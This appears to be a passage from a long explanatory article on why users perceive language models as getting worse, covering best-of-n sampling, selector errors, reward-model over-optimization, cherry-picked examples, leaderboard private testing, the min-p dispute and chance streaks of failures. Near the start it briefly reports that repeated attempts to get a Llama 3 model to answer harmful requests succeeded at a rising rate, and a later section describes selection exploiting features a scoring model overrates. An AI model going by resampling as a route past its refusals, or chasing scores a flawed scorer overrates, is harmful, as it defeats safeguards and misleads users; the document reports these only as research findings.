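*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of the resulting curve. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially, since each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Averaged over many problems, it often falls much more slowly, as a power of k, because the easy problems soon add almost nothing to the average and most of what remains comes from the few on which p is tiny.

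If, for example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, the average chance that all k attempts fail is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1/(k + 1). Going from 9 attempts to 19 then halves the failure rate, from 10% to 5%. If p were 0.5 for every task, the same increase would cut the failure rate about a thousandfold. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an exception that fits their account. When other researchers repeatedly tried to get a Llama 3 model to answer harmful requests, the failure rate fell faster than any power of k, because each attempt had more than a tiny chance of working on every request.

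### How far selection moves the output

Selection makes users more likely to receive high-scoring replies, by an amount that can be calculated. If all possible replies are ranked by score, with u as a reply's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), keeping the best of n candidates multiplies the probability of a reply at position u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With four candidates, the best replies become four times as likely, the median reply becomes half as likely, and replies at the 10th percentile become 1/250 as likely.

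The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of this factor over the replies that users receive. The logarithm of n·uⁿ⁻¹ is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n candidates is −1/n, so the divergence is:

log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is 0.64 for four candidates and 3.17 for 64. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates, according to a post by OpenAI on the mathematics of best-of-n. Ordinary best-of-n is thus a mild kind of optimization. It can only produce replies that the model would sometimes have produced anyway, and it can make a reply at most n times as likely.

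Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely replies, one right and one wrong. Selection can at most double the probability of the right one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of candidates increases. For long texts the formula is nearly exact, because the model rarely writes the same text twice.

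Beirami and colleagues also showed that a best-of-n reply beats a separate single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the selector's own score. The single draw has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of all n + 1 replies. The limit is 80% for four candidates and 98.5% for 64.

### Measured gains

The gains in practice have been smaller than these limits. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions, then used a scoring model to pick the best of 64 answers. People preferred the chosen answer to a single draw from the same model 68% of the time. This fell short of the 98.5% limit because the scoring model and the people comparing the answers sometimes disagreed. Selection still worked better than using reinforcement learning to train the model to get higher scores. People preferred the model trained that way to the original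 58% of the time.

The published results for WebGPT's largest version came from best-of-64 sampling. People preferred its answers to those of human writers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Single draws from the same model would have been weaker than these figures suggest. For their main Codex model, Chen and colleagues reported results for both one draw, which solved 28.8% of problems, and 100 draws, which solved 70.2%.

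*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger numbers of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The record for a single attempt at the time was 43%. Even a few attempts could make a cheap model competitive. DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the problems with five attempts, for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

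These results relied on the benchmark's own tests to recognize a correct solution. A developer with a new bug often has no such test, so the gain would be smaller. The researchers measured the difference by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct math problems and using majority vote or a scoring model to choose among its answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which the best of these selectors chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

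By October 2026, drawing many candidates and keeping one was a standard way to make language models and agents more accurate, according to Iyengar. Using published results from 26 models and 175 software agents, Iyengar tested simple rules for allocating a fixed amount of computing, such as always using the strongest model. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of the best choice in some setting. Iyengar's method, which first measures the models and the selector that picks among candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers, came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting. Two products that draw the same number of candidates can therefore gain very different amounts of accuracy.

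### When the selector accepts wrong answers

Once there are enough candidates, the selector becomes the main limit. Suppose a selector accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the software returns a random accepted candidate. Each candidate is both right and accepted with probability a = t·p. It is accepted, right or wrong, with probability s = t·p + f·(1 − p). Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a right answer is:

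(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The success rate is the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by the chance that the selector accepts at least one candidate. Drawing more candidates brings the second factor closer to 1 but doesn't change the first. If 30% of candidates are right and the selector accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the success rate can't exceed 66%, no matter how many candidates are drawn.

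Drawing more candidates can also lower quality. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write functions until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked it with a much more thorough set. If a wrong function did some harm, as a hidden bug would, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When that harm was larger than the benefit of a correct function, the best number for a weak model could be zero. Functions for easy problems pass within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on hard problems, where a function that passes the basic tests is more likely to be wrong.

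Adding candidates can therefore change the kind of failure users see. Instead of code that fails immediately, they may get more code that passes the available tests but breaks later. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong functions that passed the tests were less readable, with worse naming and commenting. A user could reasonably feel that the service had got worse even if its overall success rate had risen.

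Adding selectors doesn't always help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that on MATH-500, a set of math problems, at least six of eight language models used as judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases. A majority vote makes accepted answers less likely to be right if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Voting had this effect on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

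Tests can also reject good answers or give inconsistent results. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had "flaky" tests, which could pass a solution on one run and fail it on the next. Flaky tests add randomness to the selection, so the same candidates can produce a different winner each time.

### Over-optimizing the score

With enough candidates, some will have features that the scoring model overrates, such as a confident tone, and best-of-n will select those candidates. The score keeps rising as more are drawn, but the true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

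Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so a large scoring model took the place of people and defined the true quality. The researchers trained smaller scoring models on its judgements, used them as selectors, and checked the winners with the large one. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true gain from best-of-n followed this formula:

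R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the selector. True quality rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it with up to 60,000. Selectors trained on more data gave higher true quality and less over-optimization. Random errors in the score don't fully explain the decline, because in the earlier calculation, independent, normally distributed errors reduce the gain but never reverse it.

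Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of training data. They trained scoring models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 candidates. The highest true gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. A company can easily draw more candidates, but the extra ones soon stop helping without a better scoring model.

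Over-optimization can make outputs worse after a change meant to improve them. A company might raise the number of candidates, see higher scores in its own tests, and give users replies they like less. This is unlikely with a few candidates, unless the scoring model is very poor. Four candidates give a divergence of 0.64 nats. In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall, although the two methods are not directly comparable at the same divergence.

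### From four candidates to one

Suppose a service generates four candidate answers to each request, each with an independent 30% chance of being right, and returns the best one. If it always picks a correct answer when there is one, it succeeds 76% of the time. If it then starts generating only one answer per request, its success rate falls to 30%, even though the model's weights haven't changed and the company can truthfully tell users that they are still getting the same snapshot.

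Switching to a single candidate lowers quality less if the selector was imperfect. The table applies Iyengar's formula to four candidates and counts a request as a failure if the selector accepts none of them. After the switch, the service returns its single candidate unchecked.

| Selector | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Success with four candidates | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
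| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 76% | 30% |
| Good | 90% | 20% | 58% | 30% |
| Weak | 70% | 50% | 36% | 30% |

Users of the service with the good selector would still see a large decline, from about three successes in five to fewer than one in three. With the weak selector, the 6-point loss would be hard to notice without a large test. If a selector accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, switching to a single candidate could improve the results.

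The loss would also differ between users. With a perfect selector, it is largest for tasks on which a single attempt succeeds about 37% of the time, where success falls from 84% with four candidates to 37% with one. If each attempt has a 1% chance, success falls only from 4% to 1%. A user with easy tasks might still notice a change. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, failures rise from about one in 160,000 requests to one in 20.

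A developer with a good test suite could recover most of the lost quality by sending each request four times and keeping a reply that passes, but someone who uses a chat app for essays would have to read four replies and choose one.

These figures show how changing the number of candidates could affect quality, but they are not evidence that any provider has changed it. The faults OpenAI found in Codex in September 2026 and the routing bug Anthropic described were unrelated to the number of candidates. Attributing a particular decline to this setting would require the provider's own account or records of how many candidates it drew before and after.

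## How choosing favourites inflates the impression of a model

Someone who regenerates a reply until they like it is doing best-of-n sampling by hand, without anyone counting the draws. The user tends to remember the reply they kept, and other people see only that one. If the user later gets busy and accepts the first reply, the quality of the replies they accept falls, just as it does when a service goes from generating several candidates to generating one.

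### From one retry to a famous example

Selection has a stronger effect on long exchanges, because the user can select at every step. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, people mostly used it to continue a text. They could undo a continuation, retry it, or trim it at the point where it went wrong. If each of ten continuations has a 70% chance of being good, all ten will be good only 3% of the time. A user who allows up to three tries at each step gets ten good ones 76% of the time, and needs only about four extra tries on average. Trimming probably helps further, because the model then continues from better text.

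Discarded attempts often go unrecorded. Many people first tried GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that did not save all of a player's edits and retries. So even a full transcript of a game showed only the attempts the player had kept.

People post amusing transcripts more often than dull ones, and journalists can do the same. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, mention a complaint that The Economist had picked the most coherent and funny replies for its interview with GPT-2, the model before GPT-3.

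Finally, readers upvote and repost the examples they like best. Suppose twenty users each share the best of five replies, and readers pass on only the best of those twenty. That reply is the best of 100 draws, though no one had to read more than twenty. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. On a scale where replies average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, that is 95 instead of 82. A newcomer who tries the model once has only about a 1% chance of getting a reply as good as the one that was passed on.

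Warning readers that the outputs were selected doesn't fully correct their impression of the model. One early user of GPT-3 pointed out that telling readers only 30% of completions were right is not the same as making them read the other 70%.

### How many samples it takes to find a good one

A gallery of favourites is more informative if its maker also reports how many samples they read. In 2020, an experienced user of OpenAI's models estimated how many poems it took to find one worth showing. The estimate was a few hundred for the smallest version of GPT-2, 50 to 100 for the largest, and only three to five for GPT-3 with a good prompt.

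Someone accused of cherry-picking can therefore reply that a low ratio of attempts to good poems is a sign of ability. This is a good reply if they report the ratio and keep the same threshold for what counts as good. Suppose the quality of poems follows a normal distribution. If one poem in 100 is good enough, the threshold is 2.3 standard deviations above the model's average, and if one in five is good enough, it is only 0.8 above. Going from one in 100 to one in five would mean that average quality had risen by about 1.5 standard deviations, a large improvement even though four poems in five still fail.

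Users' standards change. Suppose a user accepts one poem in five and then, after months of reading them, raises the standard by one standard deviation. The user will now accept only about one in 30. The model will seem to have become six times worse at poetry, and the count of samples will appear to confirm it, but only the user's taste has changed. The 2020 estimates have a similar weakness, since they are one person's rough figures and GPT-3 also had better prompts. If that person's standards rose as the models improved, the estimates understate the progress.

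One correct solution to a hard, unfamiliar problem is good evidence that a model can solve such problems at least occasionally, even if someone picked it from fifty attempts. Readers go wrong when they treat that solution as typical and expect their own first attempt to work.

### When people share the failures

Critics also choose which replies to share, and failures may spread even faster than successes. On the scale above, the worst of 100 replies scores 45 on average. If most shared examples are enthusiasts' favourites when a model comes out and critics' favourites a month later, the typical shared example could fall from about 95 to about 45 while the model stays the same. This is an extreme case, because both kinds of example usually circulate at once, but even a partial shift could convince people that the model had got worse.

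Bad prompts and settings can mislead people even more than selection. Choosing among 100 replies makes a good one at most 100 times as likely to reach a reader. The effect of a confusing prompt has no such limit, and can make a model almost always fail a task it would otherwise nearly always get right. Some of the errors that critics of GPT-3 shared came from prompts run at temperature 0, where greedy decoding happened to give a wrong answer, so repeating the test gave the same error.

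### Poems picked at random and poems picked by people

Köbis and Mossink tested the effect of selection. In their first study, they had GPT-2 continue poems from two opening lines and chose which results to use. They paired these with poems that untrained volunteers had written from the same lines. Judges could earn money by identifying which poem in each pair came from a person, but they were right only 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. This could mean that GPT-2's poems were generally convincing, or that the researchers had picked the few that were.

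The second study separated these explanations. The human poems now came from professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and a larger version of GPT-2 continued their opening lines. For one group of judges, the two researchers agreed on the best of GPT-2's outputs for each poem, and for the other group they drew one at random from the same outputs.

Each of 185 judges saw ten pairs. Judges who saw the random poems identified the origin correctly in 6.55 pairs on average. Those who saw the picked poems averaged 5.37, which was not significantly better than the 5 expected from guessing, so selection removed about three-quarters of the judges' advantage over chance.

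A separate group of 384 people chose the poem they liked better in each pair. On average, they preferred the human poem in 6.69 of ten pairs when the AI poem was random, and in 6.23 when the researchers had picked it. Selection made the poems much harder to recognize as AI-written but only slightly more popular. Someone who saw the picked poems and then tried GPT-2 would probably have found its poems more artificial than expected. The exact sizes of these effects depend on the taste of two people and on ten pairs of poems.

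Newer models need less help from selection to pass as human. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery took the first five poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten well-known poets, without picking the best, and mixed them with human-written poems. The 1,634 participants, who were not poetry experts, correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Since unselected poems could already pass as human, selection could hardly make them more convincing. It could still raise their quality, but the experiment can't show by how much because no group saw selected poems.

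Whether an experiment should use picked outputs depends on its question. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) tested Czech readers with 16 pairs of stanzas, each pairing a poet's own continuation of a poem with an AI's. The AI stanzas were meant to resemble what will dominate online platforms, not to show the most that AI can do in poetry. A company's demonstration is usually meant to show the most its model can do, but a new customer may take it as evidence of what the model typically produces.

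### Picking among versions of a model

Companies also choose among versions of a model before releasing one, sometimes with the help of a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, receive replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%.

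Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could privately test several versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google in a three-month period shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

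Every score contains some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. The version with the highest score is therefore likely to be lucky as well as good. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Anyone who published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

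The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in Cohere's own tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, but each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points, so the gap could be partly real and partly due to chance.

The size of the effect is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which is hard to reconcile. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the versions' scores varied. The objection is sound because the expected gain is proportional to that spread. LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

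LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of about 14 points, because a score has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, and the best of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high. This overestimate shrinks as visitors who had no part in the selection vote. If old and new votes count equally, another 3,000 would halve it.

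An 11-point error matters to a company that wants first place, but users could not notice it, because it would make a model that wins 50% of its comparisons look like one that wins 51.6%. Luck in private testing is therefore a poor explanation for a customer's feeling that a model is much worse than its rank.

Real differences between versions can matter more. The version that Arena visitors like best may have a friendly, chatty style that doesn't help a programmer much, and customers may get a different version. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users were confused because they found it worse than models ranked below it. One possible reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, optimized for conversation. The users' model did differ from the praised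 one, but it had not declined.

In a short first reply to the criticism, LMArena said it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison objected that this skipped the main problem, because a company could still submit dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and drop the rest. In its longer reply, LMArena planned to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. New votes remove the luck from a score, but readers can't learn from them how many other versions the company tried.

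### Picking among settings: the dispute over min-p

Researchers who compare sampling settings face the same problem. Each setting they try is another draw, so a method tried at more settings has a better chance of producing the highest score. The sampling rule min-p became the subject of a detailed argument about this.

Min-p drops every token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 0.67, the sampler keeps tokens with a probability of at least 0.067. If the top token's probability is 0.98, the threshold rises to 0.098 and only that token remains. The sampler therefore keeps more tokens when many continuations are plausible than when the model is confident in one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, reported that min-p improved the quality and variety of text, and that human judges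 preferred it.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the data and disagreed. Human judges had scored min-p, top-p and plain temperature sampling, but the original paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. The critics included those scores and made 12 comparisons, testing min-p against each of the other two methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after a correction for the number of comparisons, which guards against finding a difference by luck. The original analysis had instead pooled all the conditions, including one in which top-p had a very poor setting.

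The choice of settings also favoured min-p when a language model judged the writing. Min-p had about twice as many settings to choose from as top-p and about ten times as many as plain sampling. The original paper reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01 rather than 50.14) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07 rather than 50.43), which gave min-p a lead of 1.94 points. The lead would have been 1.58 points using the higher score for both methods, and 0.07 using the lower score for both.

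To make a fairer comparison, the critics ran nine models, each before and after its final training, on the math test GSM8K at 31 temperatures and with many cut-off values. They drew equal numbers of settings for each method and compared the best scores. Min-p did about as well as the others. In a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) wrote that the project began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to feel that all the methods were roughly equal and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

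The original team responded by running a second study with human judges. The critics analysed its data and again found no advantage at the settings that gave the best text. In a later version of their paper, Nguyen and colleagues still reported that people preferred min-p. They also defended comparing methods at the same temperature, because users often choose a temperature first. Their own results for the small model Mistral 7B show why this choice matters so much:

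| Test | Temperature | Accuracy with top-p | Accuracy with min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 2.0 | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| GSM8K (math) | 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| GSM8K (math) | 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |

At a high temperature, min-p is far better, but its 26.3% on GPQA is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Both methods do best at 0.7, where they are about equal. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures, where overall quality is lower. A user who adopts it at an ordinary temperature because of the headline results will probably see no improvement, and might wrongly conclude that something has gone wrong since the tests.

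### Why disappointment follows adoption

A user can make the same mistake with a much smaller test. Suppose two models each succeed on 70% of a user's tasks. The user tries five prompts on each model and adopts the one that does better. With n prompts and a success rate of p, the standard deviation of a trial score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/5) ≈ 0.205

The higher of two draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's trial score overstates its true success rate by about 0.56 × 20.5, or 12 percentage points. An exact calculation, which accounts for the number of successful prompts being a whole number, gives 11 points. On average, the user sees a success rate of about 81% in the trial and 70% afterwards.

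If the user later tries five similar prompts on the adopted model, the new score will be lower than the trial score 51% of the time and higher 20% of the time. Among users who notice a difference, about five will see a decline for every two who see an improvement, even though the model is as good as before.

Trying more models makes the error larger. With five equally good models and five prompts each, the winner averages 92% in the trial, 22 points too high. The error shrinks slowly as the number of prompts grows, and with two models it is still nearly 4 points after fifty prompts each.

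Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It doesn't require the options to be equal, or any bias in the individual estimates. Let V be a model's trial score and μ its true success rate, and suppose each trial score is right on average. The user chooses the model with the highest V. Then:

E[V of the chosen model] ≥ E[V of the truly best model] = μ of the truly best model ≥ E[μ of the chosen model]

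The first step holds because the chosen model has the highest trial score, and the last because no model has a higher true rate than the best one. The chosen model's score is therefore too high on average, except in special cases such as a trial with no noise. Choosing the winner can still be sensible, since it is more likely than its rivals to be the best model, but the user is mistaken to expect it to keep scoring as high as it did in the trial.

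Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected before the trial, and further when the trial is noisier. Suppose a user expects models of this kind to succeed about 70% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models. The weight on the trial score should be the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. With five prompts, this is 25/(25 + 420), or about 6%. Even a perfect trial score should then raise the estimate from 70% to only about 72%, though most people would raise theirs far more.

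Disappointment can also arise without any comparison, through regression to the mean. A more ordinary result usually follows an unusually good one, because the good one was partly luck. Suppose many people try a single model with a 70% success rate on five prompts each, and only the roughly 53% who get at least four successes keep using it. Their success rate in the trial averaged 86%, so they see an average fall of 16 points when their later results return to 70%.

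The people who left had averaged 52%. They would have seen an 18-point improvement if they had stayed, but they are no longer there to report it. The remaining users therefore share an honest impression of decline that nobody contradicts. Someone who responds by running a new trial and switching to its winner can see the same decline again, and may conclude that every model gets worse soon after they adopt it.

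The drop in these examples is several times larger than the usual effect of changing the temperature between 0 and 1, so selection can easily produce a drop that a user would notice. But it comes soon after the user picks a favourite, so selection can't explain why someone who has used a model every day for six months suddenly starts getting worse replies.

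## How often chance alone gives a user a run of bad outputs

Someone who has used the same model every day for six months can still get a day of terrible outputs by chance. This requires only enough requests, whereas the optimizer's curse requires choosing between models.

### Bad days on an unchanged service

Suppose a user makes 20 requests a day, and each one fails with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. The user sees 6 failures on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 2. The chance of 11 or more is:

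P(X ≥ 11) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.017

The sum runs over k from 11 to 20. On 1.7% of days, therefore, more than half of the user's requests fail. If a million people use the service this way, this happens to about 17,000 of them on any given day. A single user has a 29% chance of at least one such day in 20 working days, and an almost 99% chance in a year of 250 working days.

Streaks of bad outputs are more common than most people expect. The chance that any given five consecutive requests all fail is only 0.24%, but a user who makes 400 requests in a month has a 49% chance of at least one such streak.

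A day with 11 failures is still some evidence of a fault. If a fault raised the failure rate to 50%, 41% of days would have 11 or more failures, 24 times as many as normal. But large faults are rare. If a user thinks there is a 1% chance of such a fault on any given day, a day with 11 or more failures should raise that estimate to about 20%. This calculation applies to the user's own day but not to one they read about online, because 17,000 users could write such a post on any day of the year, even without a fault.

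### Why failures come in clusters

The calculation assumed that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, but within a conversation it often does. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." If the assistant takes this to mean before 6 p.m., every flight it then proposes is wrong. Starting again removes the misunderstanding but also discards what the assistant had understood correctly, and the mistake may recur. The researchers' method estimates which earlier interpretation is wrong, then checks or removes it. After a first failure, it needed 46–79% fewer extra exchanges than the best alternative tested.

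*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes a similar case in which an agent repeatedly changed the wrong setting of an animation even though the user kept correcting it. The user might count five or six failures in that session, but they all came from one wrong assumption.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much conversations add to this risk in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete instruction or piece by piece, with another model playing the user. Average performance fell from 90% to 65% when the instructions came in pieces. The models' best conversations were only slightly worse than their best attempts with a complete instruction, but the gap between their best and worst results grew a lot. Models guessed at missing details, offered a full answer too early and then relied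 on it. Newer models still have this problem, according to *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), though the size of the loss depends on the model and the task.

Models can also copy their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the later turns became. Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, so copied mistakes should cause less clustering of bad outputs today than they did a few years ago. Reasoning protects less when the model has misunderstood what the user wants.

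To see how much clustering matters, suppose the 20 requests come in four sessions of five. One session in five goes wrong at the start, and 90% of its requests fail. In the other sessions, 15% fail. The overall failure rate is still 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%, but the days are much less alike:

| | Independent requests | Requests in sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 3.4 |
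| Days with 11 or more failures | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Days with 2 or fewer failures | 3.5% | 17% |
| Chance of a day with 11 or more in 20 working days | 29% | 90% |

In general, if n requests come in sessions of m, and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same session, the variance of the daily count is:

np(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In this example ρ is 0.43, which makes the variance 2.7 times as large. Very good days become more common too, so a user can easily have one of the best days of the month and then one of the worst the next day. A user who starts a new conversation at the first sign of trouble should have fewer very bad days.

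### A steady rate and a sudden spike

Chance gives some users a bad day every day, but it doesn't explain a large increase in their number from one week to the next. Among a million independent users, an average of about 17,100 have 11 or more failures each day, with a standard deviation of only 130, so the count should stay within about 1.5% of its average on 95% of days. Clustering of failures within sessions raises the average number of these users, but it hardly weakens this argument, because one user's bad session doesn't affect another's.

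The daily number of complaints varies proportionally more than the number of users having a bad day, because few people post. If one in 1,000 of the users having a bad day posts about it, there will be about 17 posts a day, and nearly always between 9 and 25. A jump to 100 would almost never happen by chance, so it would mean that something had affected many users at once, either a real change or increased attention to the issue.

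A small but real decline in quality can make very bad days much more common, even when a company's average quality score barely moves. If the failure rate rises from 30% to 35%, the average user gets one more failure a day, which is hard to notice. But the share of days with 11 or more failures triples, from 1.7% to 5.3%, so about 53,000 people have a very bad day instead of 17,000.

Attention can have an equally large effect. If a popular post raises the share of unlucky users who write about their bad outputs from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the number of posts rises from 17 to 170 even though the service hasn't changed. In 2023, behnamoh's post on the forum Hacker News, *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, received 947 points, the site's measure of upvotes. Many people found the question interesting or agreed with it, but the points don't measure how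 many had seen a change in their own work.

In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), Reddit users discussing OpenAI's releases complain about lost depth and creativity, but also about missing features and an app that ignored their choice of model. The number of angry posts after a launch therefore doesn't measure how many replies were bad. The content of the complaints is more informative than their number. A fault often produces similar failures that began at about the same time, whereas increased attention leads people to report a mixture of problems, some of them months old.

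The steady total also depends on the failure rate staying the same from hour to hour. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested this in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* by sending one physics problem to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. The 6,930 scores showed no overall drift, but about 20% of the variation in the ten-reply averages followed repeating patterns that the researchers interpret as daily and weekly cycles. Together, these cycles could move the average by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

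They suggest that busy servers may be the cause, but they had no data on server load. The result also comes from a single problem, and none of the strongest cycles was exactly 24 hours long, which they explain by the daily pattern changing over the week. If the cycles are real, people who work during the hours when outputs are worse would have more bad days than the simple model predicts. Complaints would then rise and fall every week rather than jump once and stay high.

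### Does heavier use reveal old flaws?

On July 13, 2023, Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice president of product, denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber. He hypothesized that people start to notice problems they hadn't seen before when they use a model more heavily (Digital Trends, 2023). Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, also thought it more likely that users had grown used to the model than that it had declined.

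Suppose a model has a flaw that appears in 1% of requests. Someone who makes two requests a day has a 33% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 working days, while someone who makes 20 a day has a 98% chance. A user who goes from two requests a day to 20 will probably discover the flaw that month and may think it is new. However, the share of bad replies stays the same, so heavier use can't explain why a user who keeps count sees that share go up.

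The hypothesis could also mean that users become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence. It studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models with fixed versions. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share over the period was 17.1%. Among votes in 2024 that picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end as at the start, so voters could still tell which answer was better.

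The same voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, so changes in who was voting can't explain the rise. Adjusting for how many votes a person had already cast only reduced it to 1.50 points a month, so heavier use seems to be only part of the reason. People who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote, perhaps because using better AI elsewhere had raised their expectations. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before.

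The data contain no prompts, so voters may have asked harder questions in ways the researchers couldn't measure, although adjusting for language, subject and difficulty barely changed the trend. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They also couldn't tell whether voters wanted better answers or were just checking them more carefully. Either would support Welinder's general idea that the user had changed, not the model.

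If users who reject 30% of replies became stricter at a pace similar to the drift in the votes, they would reject 35% after about three months, and days with 11 or more rejected replies would become three times as common. But that drift was less than half a point a week, which is too slow to explain complaints that multiply in a few days.

Welinder's explanation was also incomplete for GPT-4 itself. Six days after his post, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published a study in which the March and June versions behaved differently on several tasks, so the model had changed as well. Welinder had asked users for examples of decline. In one, GPT-4 answered a question correctly only on the second attempt, which he called a bug, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*. It may have been one, but random sampling would often produce the same result.

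### Did GPT-4 write less in December?

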